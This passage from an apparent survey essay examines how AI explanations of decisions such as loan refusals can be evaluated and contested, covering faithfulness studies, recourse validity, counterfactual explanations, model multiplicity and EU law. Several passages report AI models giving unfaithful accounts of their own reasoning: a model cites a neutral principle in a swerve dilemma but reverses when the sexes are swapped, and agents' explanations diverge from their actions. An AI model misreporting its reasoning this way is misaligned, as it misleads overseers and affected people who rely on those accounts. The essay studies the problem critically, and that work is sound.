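Tests with hints look for failures, so they can't show how useful an ordinary explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculate:

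gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases. However, depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

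GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations when deciding whether a car should swerve. Going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

It is less clear whether models have special insight into themselves. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were better than those of other models, even stronger ones, and attribute this partly to self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such self-knowledge. They trained each of two small models to predict how changes in a prompt would affect its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Neither result refutes the other, because the first study compared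 written explanations from 18 models and the second compared yes-or-no predictions from two.

The evidence on whether larger models explain themselves better is also mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in one family of open models, but they found no clear trend among commercial models.

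### Tracing a model's internal computation

If a model's own account can be wrong, researchers might instead look inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features and labels each one. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.

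The researchers first collected odd behaviour from real use and ran experiments to find out what changed it. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original conversation and a proposed change, and predicted whether the change would affect the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant concept and the behaviour but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

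In a loan decision, such a tool might show that the model represented the applicant's religion while reading the application. It might show the same for any application that mentions religion, including those where religion made no difference. To find out whether religion mattered for this applicant, someone has to change the application or the model's activations and see whether the recommendation changes.

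Karvonen and colleagues excluded such interventions because they would have revealed the answer, so their result doesn't count against methods that alter activations or trace circuits through a network. Similar tools have helped researchers find behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Internal tracing could be most valuable for questions that no edit to the input can settle, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected a test. *What Would Falsify It?* adds that when an explanation omits a cause, only the internal computation can show whether the model used that cause in producing the explanation. Knowing this would help a developer who wants better self-explanations more than a customer who wants to know about a loan.

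The bank can help the customer more cheaply by rerunning the model with one missed payment instead of two, as it could with any predictive model. It should run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to identical inputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, sometimes alter an answer. If the model refuses the original application in 26 of 30 runs and the corrected one in 3 of 30, the extra missed payment affected the decision. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost roughly $1 to $2. Rerunning the model also requires no access to its internals, which a bank that rents a model usually lacks.

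### Putting another system's reasons into words

When a scorecard or another predictive model makes the decision, the language model receives the reasons and only has to put them into words. These reasons are often Shapley values, so the explanation will include any faults in them, and the language model can add faults of its own.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from credit risk. A language model received a list of features and their effects on a borrower's risk. It wrote that the borrower's age, income and wish to fund a business venture increased the risk, but the list showed that all three reduced it. Of the narrative's four checkable claims, only the one about renting a home was right. The narrative also left out the size of the loan, which increased the risk. The text was fluent and placed the borrower in the correct risk band, so a busy employee could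 easily have approved the explanation.

Software can catch reversed claims like these. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts the rank, direction and value a narrative gives for each feature, compares them with the original table and sends back corrections. To catch the missing loan amount, the software would also have to check that the narrative covers every required feature.

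### True reasons that leave people refused

A letter can pass every such check and still be useless to its reader. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied this problem in systems that decide by fixed rules.

In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets exceed $100,000, and it owns a home suitable to live in. Under Department of Housing and Urban Development rules, either fact alone disqualifies the family. The language model Gemma-4-12B received the rules, the application and the refusal, and explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the department will refuse it again because of the home.

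Arunkumar calls the missing property "recourse validity". Let x be the refused application, D(x) the decision on it, and Δ the facts the explanation cites, except those that define what the person is asking for. A student who wants one kind of grant, for instance, gains nothing from advice to apply for another. The explanation is recourse-valid if

there is an application y that differs from x only in Δ, with D(y) = "allow"

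Here, a reason is a set of facts that together force the refusal but would not if any one of them were removed. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites no facts from one of the reasons, changing the cited facts leaves that reason in place and the refusal stands. If it cites a changeable fact from every reason, the remaining facts can't force a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

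Two reasons count against the family, its assets and its home, and they have no fact in common. An explanation that gives only one of them therefore cannot show everything that would have to change for the family to be accepted. This would be different if one rule excluded people with low income and high debts, and another excluded people with low income and missed payments. An applicant excluded by both could overcome both by earning more, so a letter that cited either rule in full would include a fact worth changing.

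The invented scorecard is more flexible because points for one feature can make up for low points on another. But many lenders combine a score with fixed rules. If the bank also refuses anyone who is currently bankrupt, a bankrupt applicant with a low score has to both resolve the bankruptcy and raise the score.

Arunkumar adapted seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. For six of them, no single true reason was enough in at least 95% of possible cases where a request had several separate reasons against it. In the seventh, included as a check, all the reasons shared a fact, and a single reason was always enough. The percentages are shares of possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants.

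### Why checks of correctness miss the problem

Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models and tested whether common measures of quality could identify the recourse-valid ones. One measure was whether the explanation gave a reason that matched the rule system's record. For small models and refusals with only one reason, this measure ranked a random recourse-valid explanation above a random invalid one 93% of the time. For refusals with several reasons, across all 20 models, it did so 49% of the time, about what chance would produce.

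The measure fails because an explanation gets credit for giving one true reason even if there are others. Of the explanations that stated at least one reason correctly and completely, 37% still left the person refused.

How well another language model judged the explanations depended on the question and the model. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and their scores barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. When asked instead whether the person would succeed after changing exactly the facts in the explanation, GPT-6 Luna ranked a recourse-valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time, while Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time. To tell how reliable its judge is, a bank needs some cases with known answers, which it can calculate from its rules.

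### Which models and instructions did better

The most capable commercial models, which Arunkumar calls frontier models, did far better than small ones. On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, while the small open models, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, did so 23% to 70% of the time. Letting open models reason before answering closed much of the gap, raising the rates for four of them from 40–77% to 89–99%. Every group did worse as the number of separate reasons for refusal grew.

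| Separate reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

People with four separate problems probably most need a complete list, but even frontier models, run at low reasoning effort, failed them about one time in six. At high effort on the hardest cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

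Some obvious instructions made little difference. Three small models did no better when asked to tell the person exactly what would need to change. Asking for an explanation addressed to the applicant helped most small models, but mainly because that instruction also removed the limit of two to four sentences.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, asking for every rule that caused the refusal, did more. All 14 open models that had started below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations also became longer, and most small models cited more facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. Calculating the reasons from the rules and putting all of them in the prompt worked best. Three small models that had scored 23% to 40% then averaged 95%. A decision-maker that owns its rules can do this, so the language model only has to write the reasons clearly.

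Even these percentages are optimistic, because an explanation counts as valid if any change to the facts it cites would work, including one it never suggests. Arunkumar also tested the same three small models' advice on what should change. Carrying it out exactly as written led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases. The study did not test whether the models' output makes clear when a person can't change the relevant facts, such as citizenship or a past conviction. It also relied on a language model to extract the facts from each explanation, and no applicants took part.

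### Explanations that differ between groups

If a language model writes customers' letters, some groups may get worse ones than others. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models on 80 scenarios about jobs, medical care, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario stated a decision and asked the model to justify it. The study then changed only the person's demographic details, usually through the name, and compared the two explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and reading level.

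All eight measures differed significantly, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested only whether its size was above zero. Almost any two texts differ in length, so the texts for two white men with different names would probably have differed too, but the study did not include that comparison.

The signed differences are more informative and less uniform. Explanations for women were on average 17.3 words longer than those for men and gave more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those for white people, but this difference was not significant.

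The choice of model mattered more, with an average gap in length of 74.0 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes gave one person fewer than ten words and another several paragraphs about the same scenario. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone equally, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone. Veldanda suspects that the models learned these differences in training. Random variation would produce the same result, because an instruction about fairness can't remove it.

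*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used a design that better separates the possible causes. The study took 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, all of whom predictive models had classified unfavourably. Five language models then turned the Shapley values into explanations under three conditions: the prompt included the person's real sex, age or other protected characteristic, omitted it, or replaced it with a different value.

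Differences in accuracy came from parts of the person's data other than the protected characteristic. Certain values led models to make plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups. Differences in tone, and in how much of the result the models explained, came from including the protected characteristic in the prompt. Models then explained less to groups with a history of discrimination or negative stereotypes, or described them more negatively. A more accurate model removed the differences in accuracy, and leaving out the characteristic removed most of the other differences. A bank would need to do both, and to test its letters separately from its scorecard.

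### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to whether explanations are "actionable", meaning that they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They consider language models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very actionable. They also think existing tests of faithfulness suit language models poorly. Many delete the words an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes, but a language model may give the same answer anyway by relying on what it learned in training.

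They propose using language models to translate faithful technical explanations for laypeople, with a separate step to verify the result. They also suggest having models supply arguments for and against a decision that a person then makes. For example, a doctor might receive the evidence for and against several diagnoses. These arguments can be useful even if they don't describe how the model works, because the doctor can check them against the patient.

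For a refused borrower, the reasons that matter are the ones the bank acted on. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so actionability can't replace faithfulness here. Arunkumar's results support judging explanations by what happens when people act on them, but that test was exact only because the rules were available. If a language model makes the decision, the bank has to estimate the effect of a change by running the model repeatedly.

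### Decisions that take an agent many steps

A language model can also work as an agent, taking a series of actions before it reaches a result. For a loan, an agent might fetch the credit file, read several months of bank statements, summarise them, run the scorecard and recommend a decision. Suppose it opens another customer's statements by mistake and recommends a refusal because of high monthly spending. Its explanation accurately reports the figure it used, but the error happened three steps earlier, when it opened the wrong statements.

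Explaining such a decision requires a record of what the agent did as well as its final reasoning. *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that when a system retrieves documents, an explanation has to trace where they came from and how they influenced the result. The bank would need to record each action, document and calculation result. A reviewer could then see that the statements had the wrong customer's name on them without knowing how the model works internally.

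The record shows what information the agent had, but not which parts of it affected the decision. The agent's own comments are an unreliable guide to this. *TriEx* (2026) reports that agents' explanations often diverged from the decisions they carried out. The paper proposes a system that records a structured explanation with each decision, along with the agent's beliefs about other agents, and then checks both against the log.

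Rerunning a case is also harder with an agent than with a single recommendation. If a tester replaces the wrong bank statements with the right ones, the agent may open different files or ask the applicant for another document. A changed outcome would then reflect several differences at once. To isolate the effect of the statements, the tester can give the agent the original results of the later steps, but the agent might never have taken those steps if it had seen the correct statements.

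An auditor could instead question the agent about its decision. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the answers depend on the course of the conversation, which makes them hard to reproduce. Two auditors who ask their questions in different orders may get different accounts of the same refusal, so the bank would have to keep a record of those conversations too.

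## Which explanations help a person overturn a wrong decision

To get a refusal reversed, an applicant has to give the bank a reason to think it made a mistake. Many writers recommend counterfactual explanations for this, partly because an applicant can follow one without understanding the model, but these explanations work much better for some kinds of mistake than for others.

### How to calculate a counterfactual explanation

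Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Many such statements are true of any refusal, so they look for the smallest change that brings the desired result. Software searches for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

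λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's original data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score the person needs. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the second, d, measures how far the altered data are from the original. The software keeps raising the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Methods that can train a neural network can also carry out this search, so it works on models nobody can interpret.

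Measuring distance requires a common scale for euros, months and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person's value lies from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose that among the bank's applicants this deviation is €600 for monthly income, €200 for debt repayments, 1 for missed payments and 20 months for time at the current address. The refused applicant, who scored 53 and needed 60, could then receive any of these explanations:

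| Change that would have brought approval | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €350 more monthly income | 60 | 0.58 |
| 14 more months at the address | 60 | 0.70 |
| One fewer missed payment | 63 | 1.00 |
| €235 less in monthly debt repayments | 60.05 | 1.18 |

The extra income is the smallest change. Earning €175 more and staying 7 months longer would also add seven points, but the total distance would be 0.64. Adding up distances this way tends to favour changing few features, which keeps the explanation short.

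The result depends heavily on the scale. If the typical deviation for time at the address were 30 months, the 14 months would count as only 0.47 and the bank would mention the address instead of income, even though the applicant and the scorecard were the same. A poor measure of distance can even produce nonsense. In a test on law students' grades, one measure led to an explanation with a grade average below zero. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one may concern a correct fact that the person can't change.

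### A wrong entry in the file

Suppose again that one of the applicant's two missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, so the correct score is 63. Three of the four explanations in the table can't reveal the error, because they don't mention missed payments.

The explanation about missed payments concerns the incorrect entry, but the applicant may not notice the error unless the explanation states the recorded value. An applicant who has missed one payment may read "with one fewer missed payment, we would have approved your loan" as a comment on that payment. If the explanation instead says "our records show two missed payments, and with one we would have approved your loan", the applicant can see that the record is wrong.

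Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals help people find errors in the data used to make a decision. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and a counterfactual directs attention to data that affected the decision. This is an advantage because, in the FCA's experiment, people given an overview of all the data became worse at noticing incorrect entries.

Huang and Grote reply that nobody can ensure the person receives the right counterfactual. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her what ratio she needed, she could work out that hers was already low enough. But clerical errors tend to be random, so the bank can't know in advance which counterfactual would reveal one. Huang and Grote would rather have the bank ask applicants to confirm their records. They claim this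 guarantees that any error will be found, which is too optimistic given the FCA's results. A bank could make the check easier by listing only the values its model used and marking those where a small correction would change the decision.

### Four ways in which a model can be wrong

A wrong entry is only one kind of mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) asks what evidence should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision, judged by the decision-maker's own standards. The paper uses those standards because most disputes never reach a court, and people have to settle them by negotiating with the organisation.

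Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Three decisions can then differ:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve the applicant if they would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > 0.9, where x is the applicant's true data and p(x) is the real share of people with such data who repay.
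- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.9, where x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

A refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid the loan, and epistemically contestable if the applicant's true data justified approval. "Normative" here refers only to the bank's aim, whether or not that aim is morally right. An epistemic error arises when the model misjudges the data (p̂ differs from p) or the data are wrong (x̃ differs from x).

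A refusal can be normatively wrong even if the bank did everything right with the data it had. If 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, about 85 would repay, but the bank's rule correctly refuses all 100. Few of those 85 could prove they would have repaid, since nobody can observe repayment on a loan the bank never made.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker kinds of error. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly about some case similar to the applicant's. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if it misjudges the probability for some similar case, even if all its decisions about those cases are right. Neither gives the bank much reason to reverse its refusal of this applicant, because most models make errors somewhere.

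### Why most explanations show only a nearby error

People usually try to find mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, and it seems absurd that asking for more money should help.

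If two such similar requests deserve the same decision, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the applicant can't tell which. Perhaps the bank should have approved both. Or perhaps it should have refused both, and the tree's only error is that it would approve the hypothetical request.

This case is extreme because the researchers let the tree grow without limit and picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree classified 68% of applicants correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. The case illustrates the logic well but is weak evidence of how often a lender's model behaves like this.

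LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a simple formula, supports an even weaker conclusion. For example, a bank might approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. Its model might estimate 80% for an applicant whose true chance is 60%, and wrongly lower that estimate as the applicant's finances improve. LIME would reveal that the model has the direction wrong, but the bank would still be right to approve this applicant and everyone similar.

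Freiesleben and colleagues also examine Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision. A smaller tree refused all 83 applicants in its training data who had a certain bank account status and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. If people who want such long loans but have good savings deserve approval, the tree was wrong about ten of the 83. The other 73 can't use this to overturn their own refusals.

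For the ten applicants, the conclusion is stronger than Freiesleben and colleagues allow. If a correct rule entitles an applicant to approval, their own refusal is wrong, not just a decision on some nearby case. But the applicant could argue this from the rule and their savings alone, so the Anchor adds little.

All three arguments also assume that common sense is right, and sometimes it isn't. A bank may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old. A very high income may come from volatile self-employment, which can make repayment less likely.

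### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can show more than a nearby error. The first is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Developers make many choices that the data don't determine, such as the random numbers that start training. Different choices would have produced a model with similar overall accuracy, and that model might have approved this applicant.

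Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 30 approve the applicant and 70 refuse. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

The 30% bound describes how unreliable the process of choosing a model is for this applicant. It is not the chance that the bank was wrong to refuse them, and it doesn't show which side is right. If refusal is the correct decision, the bank's model is one of the 70 that got it right, and the applicant has no epistemic ground for complaint. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes, in medical diagnosis, between multiplicity (whether a prediction could have been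 different) and accuracy (whether it is correct).

The bound also assumes that the data on file are correct and that the bank picked its model as if at random from the same process that produced the others, with no good reason to think it better. Either assumption may fail. If all 100 models were trained on the same distorted records, they might all give the same wrong answer, and the bound would be zero.

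The result also depends on how the bank builds its set of models. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) call the same measure the "conflict ratio" in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They created artificial data in which half of the cases could be classified no better than by tossing a coin. When they trained 10,000 models on the same 8,000 examples, the models agreed far too often about those cases. When they instead trained 200 models, each on a different random sample of the examples, the level of disagreement was much closer to the correct one. A bank that changes only the random starting numbers could therefore report much less disagreement than there really is.

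A bank or an applicant could also exaggerate the disagreement among models by including weak ones. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy. On employment data, the best model was correct for 77.6% of people, so a model that was correct for 68% would qualify. A bank could reasonably object that such a model is not as good as the best one. Freiesleben and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring all the models to come from the same selection process.

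Equally good models can disagree about many people without disagreeing much about each one. On a dataset of criminal defendants, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 decision trees and found at least one dissenting tree for 48% of people. The figure rose to 52% with an exhaustive search, which found more than two million suitable trees. But a single dissenting tree among 500 is a poor reason to reopen a case. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the predictions of many equally good models can largely overlap, so multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests.

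If 30 out of 100 models produce a different decision, that seems enough to trigger a review, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight when conflict is high. But it is a weak basis for automatic reversal. A bank that reversed every refusal where 30 models would have approved the application would in effect adopt a more lenient rule for everyone, and it may have good reasons not to.

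### Wrong data and evidence the model never considered

Incorrect data give the applicant a much stronger case. If the applicant proves that the second missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the bank can correct the entry and run the scorecard again. The new score of 63 passes the bank's test. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a refusal is epistemically contestable if the model is correct. That is a strong assumption, but a bank that rejects it to defend the refusal would have to question the model it uses for everyone else.

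Finding an error helps a person overturn a decision only if correcting it would change the outcome. If the bank had recorded 6 months at the applicant's current address instead of the correct 10, the corrected score would be 55 and the refusal would stand. To find out whether a correction would help, the applicant has to see the data on file and test the correction on the model.

The third kind is overruling evidence, which is relevant facts that the model doesn't take into account. A student accused of cheating might produce drafts and a version history showing that they wrote the essay. The refused applicant might show that they were in hospital when they missed the one payment they really did miss. The scorecard has no feature for hospital stays, so nothing on file is wrong, and every model trained on the same features could produce the same refusal.

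Freiesleben and colleagues argue for considering such facts because people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, on average, a perfect model with more features never makes more normatively wrong decisions than one with fewer. As stated, the proof works only for a bank that approves anyone more likely to repay than not.

Suppose a bank approves applicants who have at least a 90% chance of repaying, and 94 of 100 similar applicants would repay. The bank approves them all and makes six mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 who would all repay and 50 of whom 44 would. The bank now refuses the second group and makes 44 mistakes, all borne by applicants who would have repaid. It still does better by its own standards, because a 90% threshold means that one default is as bad for the bank as nine refusals of good borrowers.

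In practice, the bank has no model that includes the hospital stay, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that it matters. Applicants will submit only evidence that helps them, so the reviewer may need to ask for more. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such evidence especially important when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person. Review cannot correct every wrong refusal. For example, an applicant with terrible finances might later win the lottery and be able to repay the whole loan, but no reviewer could have predicted that.

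### Which mistakes counterfactuals can expose

Counterfactuals are most useful in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Huang and Grote argue that a statement such as "if you had been white, we would have offered you an interview" can be enough on its own to demand a review. The person doesn't have to show that the model's prediction was inaccurate, because the employer should not have relied on race at all.

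In the test on law students, a neural network predicted first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction was a score of 33.5 and being white, so the prediction depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

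An employer that chooses which explanation to give could hide discrimination. Suppose a rejected applicant called Kenji would have got the job with another year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The employer might mention only the experience, especially if that is the smaller change. Huang and Grote think Kenji should be able to rely on either fact. A bank or employer that always reports the smallest change could follow its procedure and still never mention race.

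Changing only a person's race or only their sex might make no difference, even if changing both would lead to an interview. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 possible combinations of changes. Some counterfactuals also need further evidence before they show discrimination. Kyle Behm, who was rejected for service jobs after taking personality tests, would have needed to show that his illness lowered his score but didn't affect his work.

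Counterfactuals can also help when a generally accurate model makes a mistake about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet suggests what to object to, and his diagnosis is the overruling evidence that supports the objection. Connecting the two requires medical knowledge that many patients lack.

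### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and submit them to the model a limited number of times. Kenji could ask about race even if the employer would rather discuss his experience, so the employer could no longer select only the answers that suit it. People also often know facts about themselves that suggest what to test.

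The loan applicant might need only one query to learn that something in the bank's file differs from what they know. They could enter their income, debts, time at the address and one missed payment as they know them, and receive a score of 63 instead of the bank's 53. They would still need to see the recorded values to find out what was different.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out a more detailed proposal, under which people could request access within 30 days of an adverse decision and submit up to 50 queries to the same version of the model that produced the original output. In one example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This doesn't guarantee her an interview, but the employer has to justify the difference. The employer might object that the altered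 application no longer makes sense if it still lists jobs from the 1990s, so it would help Maria to test a version with consistent dates too.

Stewart also surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the finished cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of 109 where they had access to evidence and in 1 of 11 where they had none. The comparison only weakly supports the proposal because lawyers take cases they can prove, one person classified all the cases, and a second table in the paper gives slightly different totals. Stewart accepts that selection probably explains much of the difference and bases the argument on procedural fairness instead.

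### Privacy, copying and gaming

Each query reveals something about the model. Huang and Grote note that attackers may be able to infer sensitive information from the answers, and that methods for protecting privacy work only if the number of queries is limited. More queries give an applicant a better chance of finding a mistake, so the limit should depend on what is at stake.

Competitors could also use the answers to copy a model. A limit of 50 queries wouldn't protect a simple scorecard, although Stewart argues that it prevents copying. The invented scorecard consists of a constant and four weights. An applicant who knows their recorded data and their score of 53 could work out all five numbers with four well-chosen queries, if the interface returned exact scores. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would make this slower. The limit protects complex models better, because they have far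 more to discover. Having a scorecard copied may be tolerable anyway, given that SCHUFA publishes its points.

Someone who knows how a model works may also try to obtain a loan they can't repay. A query alone won't reverse a refusal, because the bank still demands proof, but what they learn from it could help them misstate their circumstances in the next application. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to adapt to a model, which could increase inequality over time.

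A company could also cheat by programming its system to treat test queries more fairly than real applications, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits with unusual queries, and penalties for treating tests differently.

### The burden on the person

Queries help only people who know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their own habits better than anyone but can't tell which ones matter. Behm knew his diagnosis but might not have connected it with a personality test. When people can make only a few queries, they also have to decide whether to pursue their strongest suspicion or try many, and caseworkers could help them decide.

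Providing the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues want would also cost the decision-maker money. A bank would have to train many models, each meeting the same fairness standards, and respond to people who send in additional information. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether an organisation should automate its decisions if it can't support people in contesting them.

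A bank could do much of this work for the applicant. Stewart estimates that 10 to 15 standard queries would cover the usual protected characteristics, and the bank could run those before it refuses anyone. It could also ask applicants to confirm their recorded data at that stage, when a phone call can correct an error such as a namesake's missed payment before anyone loses a loan over it. Applicants could then use their own queries to test suspicions that the bank wouldn't think of.

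## What the law requires decision-makers to tell people

A bank could let refused applicants query its model, or ask applicants to confirm their records before deciding, but applicants can insist only on what the law requires. In the European Union (EU), the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers the use of personal data, and the newer AI Act, which covers AI systems. The United States has no general equivalent, but federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and a few states have begun to regulate automated decisions in other fields.

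### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

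Article 15 adds a right of access, which lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the GDPR but create no duties. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would nevertheless create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it gave people only a right to learn in general terms how a system works. Selbst and Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

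On the narrow view, the bank in the loan example could have given every applicant the same explanation, that its scorecard considers income, debt repayments, missed payments and time at the current address. On the wider view, it would have had to tell the refused applicant something about the 53 points.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers decisions, and credit bureaus used to argue that they didn't make any, because they only supplied scores and the banks decided. But a bank often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, so the applicant might not get an explanation from either.

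The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. The Court held that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score automatically and the lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to grant the loan.

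The Court thus treated an output as a decision, which puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the model. It did not say exactly how much influence an output must have to count as one. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain bureau score clearly draws strongly on that score. The case is harder when a lender combines the score with its own data and lets employees approve exceptions, and applicants may not know which kind of lender they are dealing with.

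### The €10 phone contract

The dispute over explanations came before the same court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified only as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a company that assesses people's creditworthiness, had used an automated assessment to judge that her finances were insufficient for the contract.

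CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at its prediction.

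That ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had provided nothing new. CK challenged the council before Vienna's Administrative Court, which now had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum:

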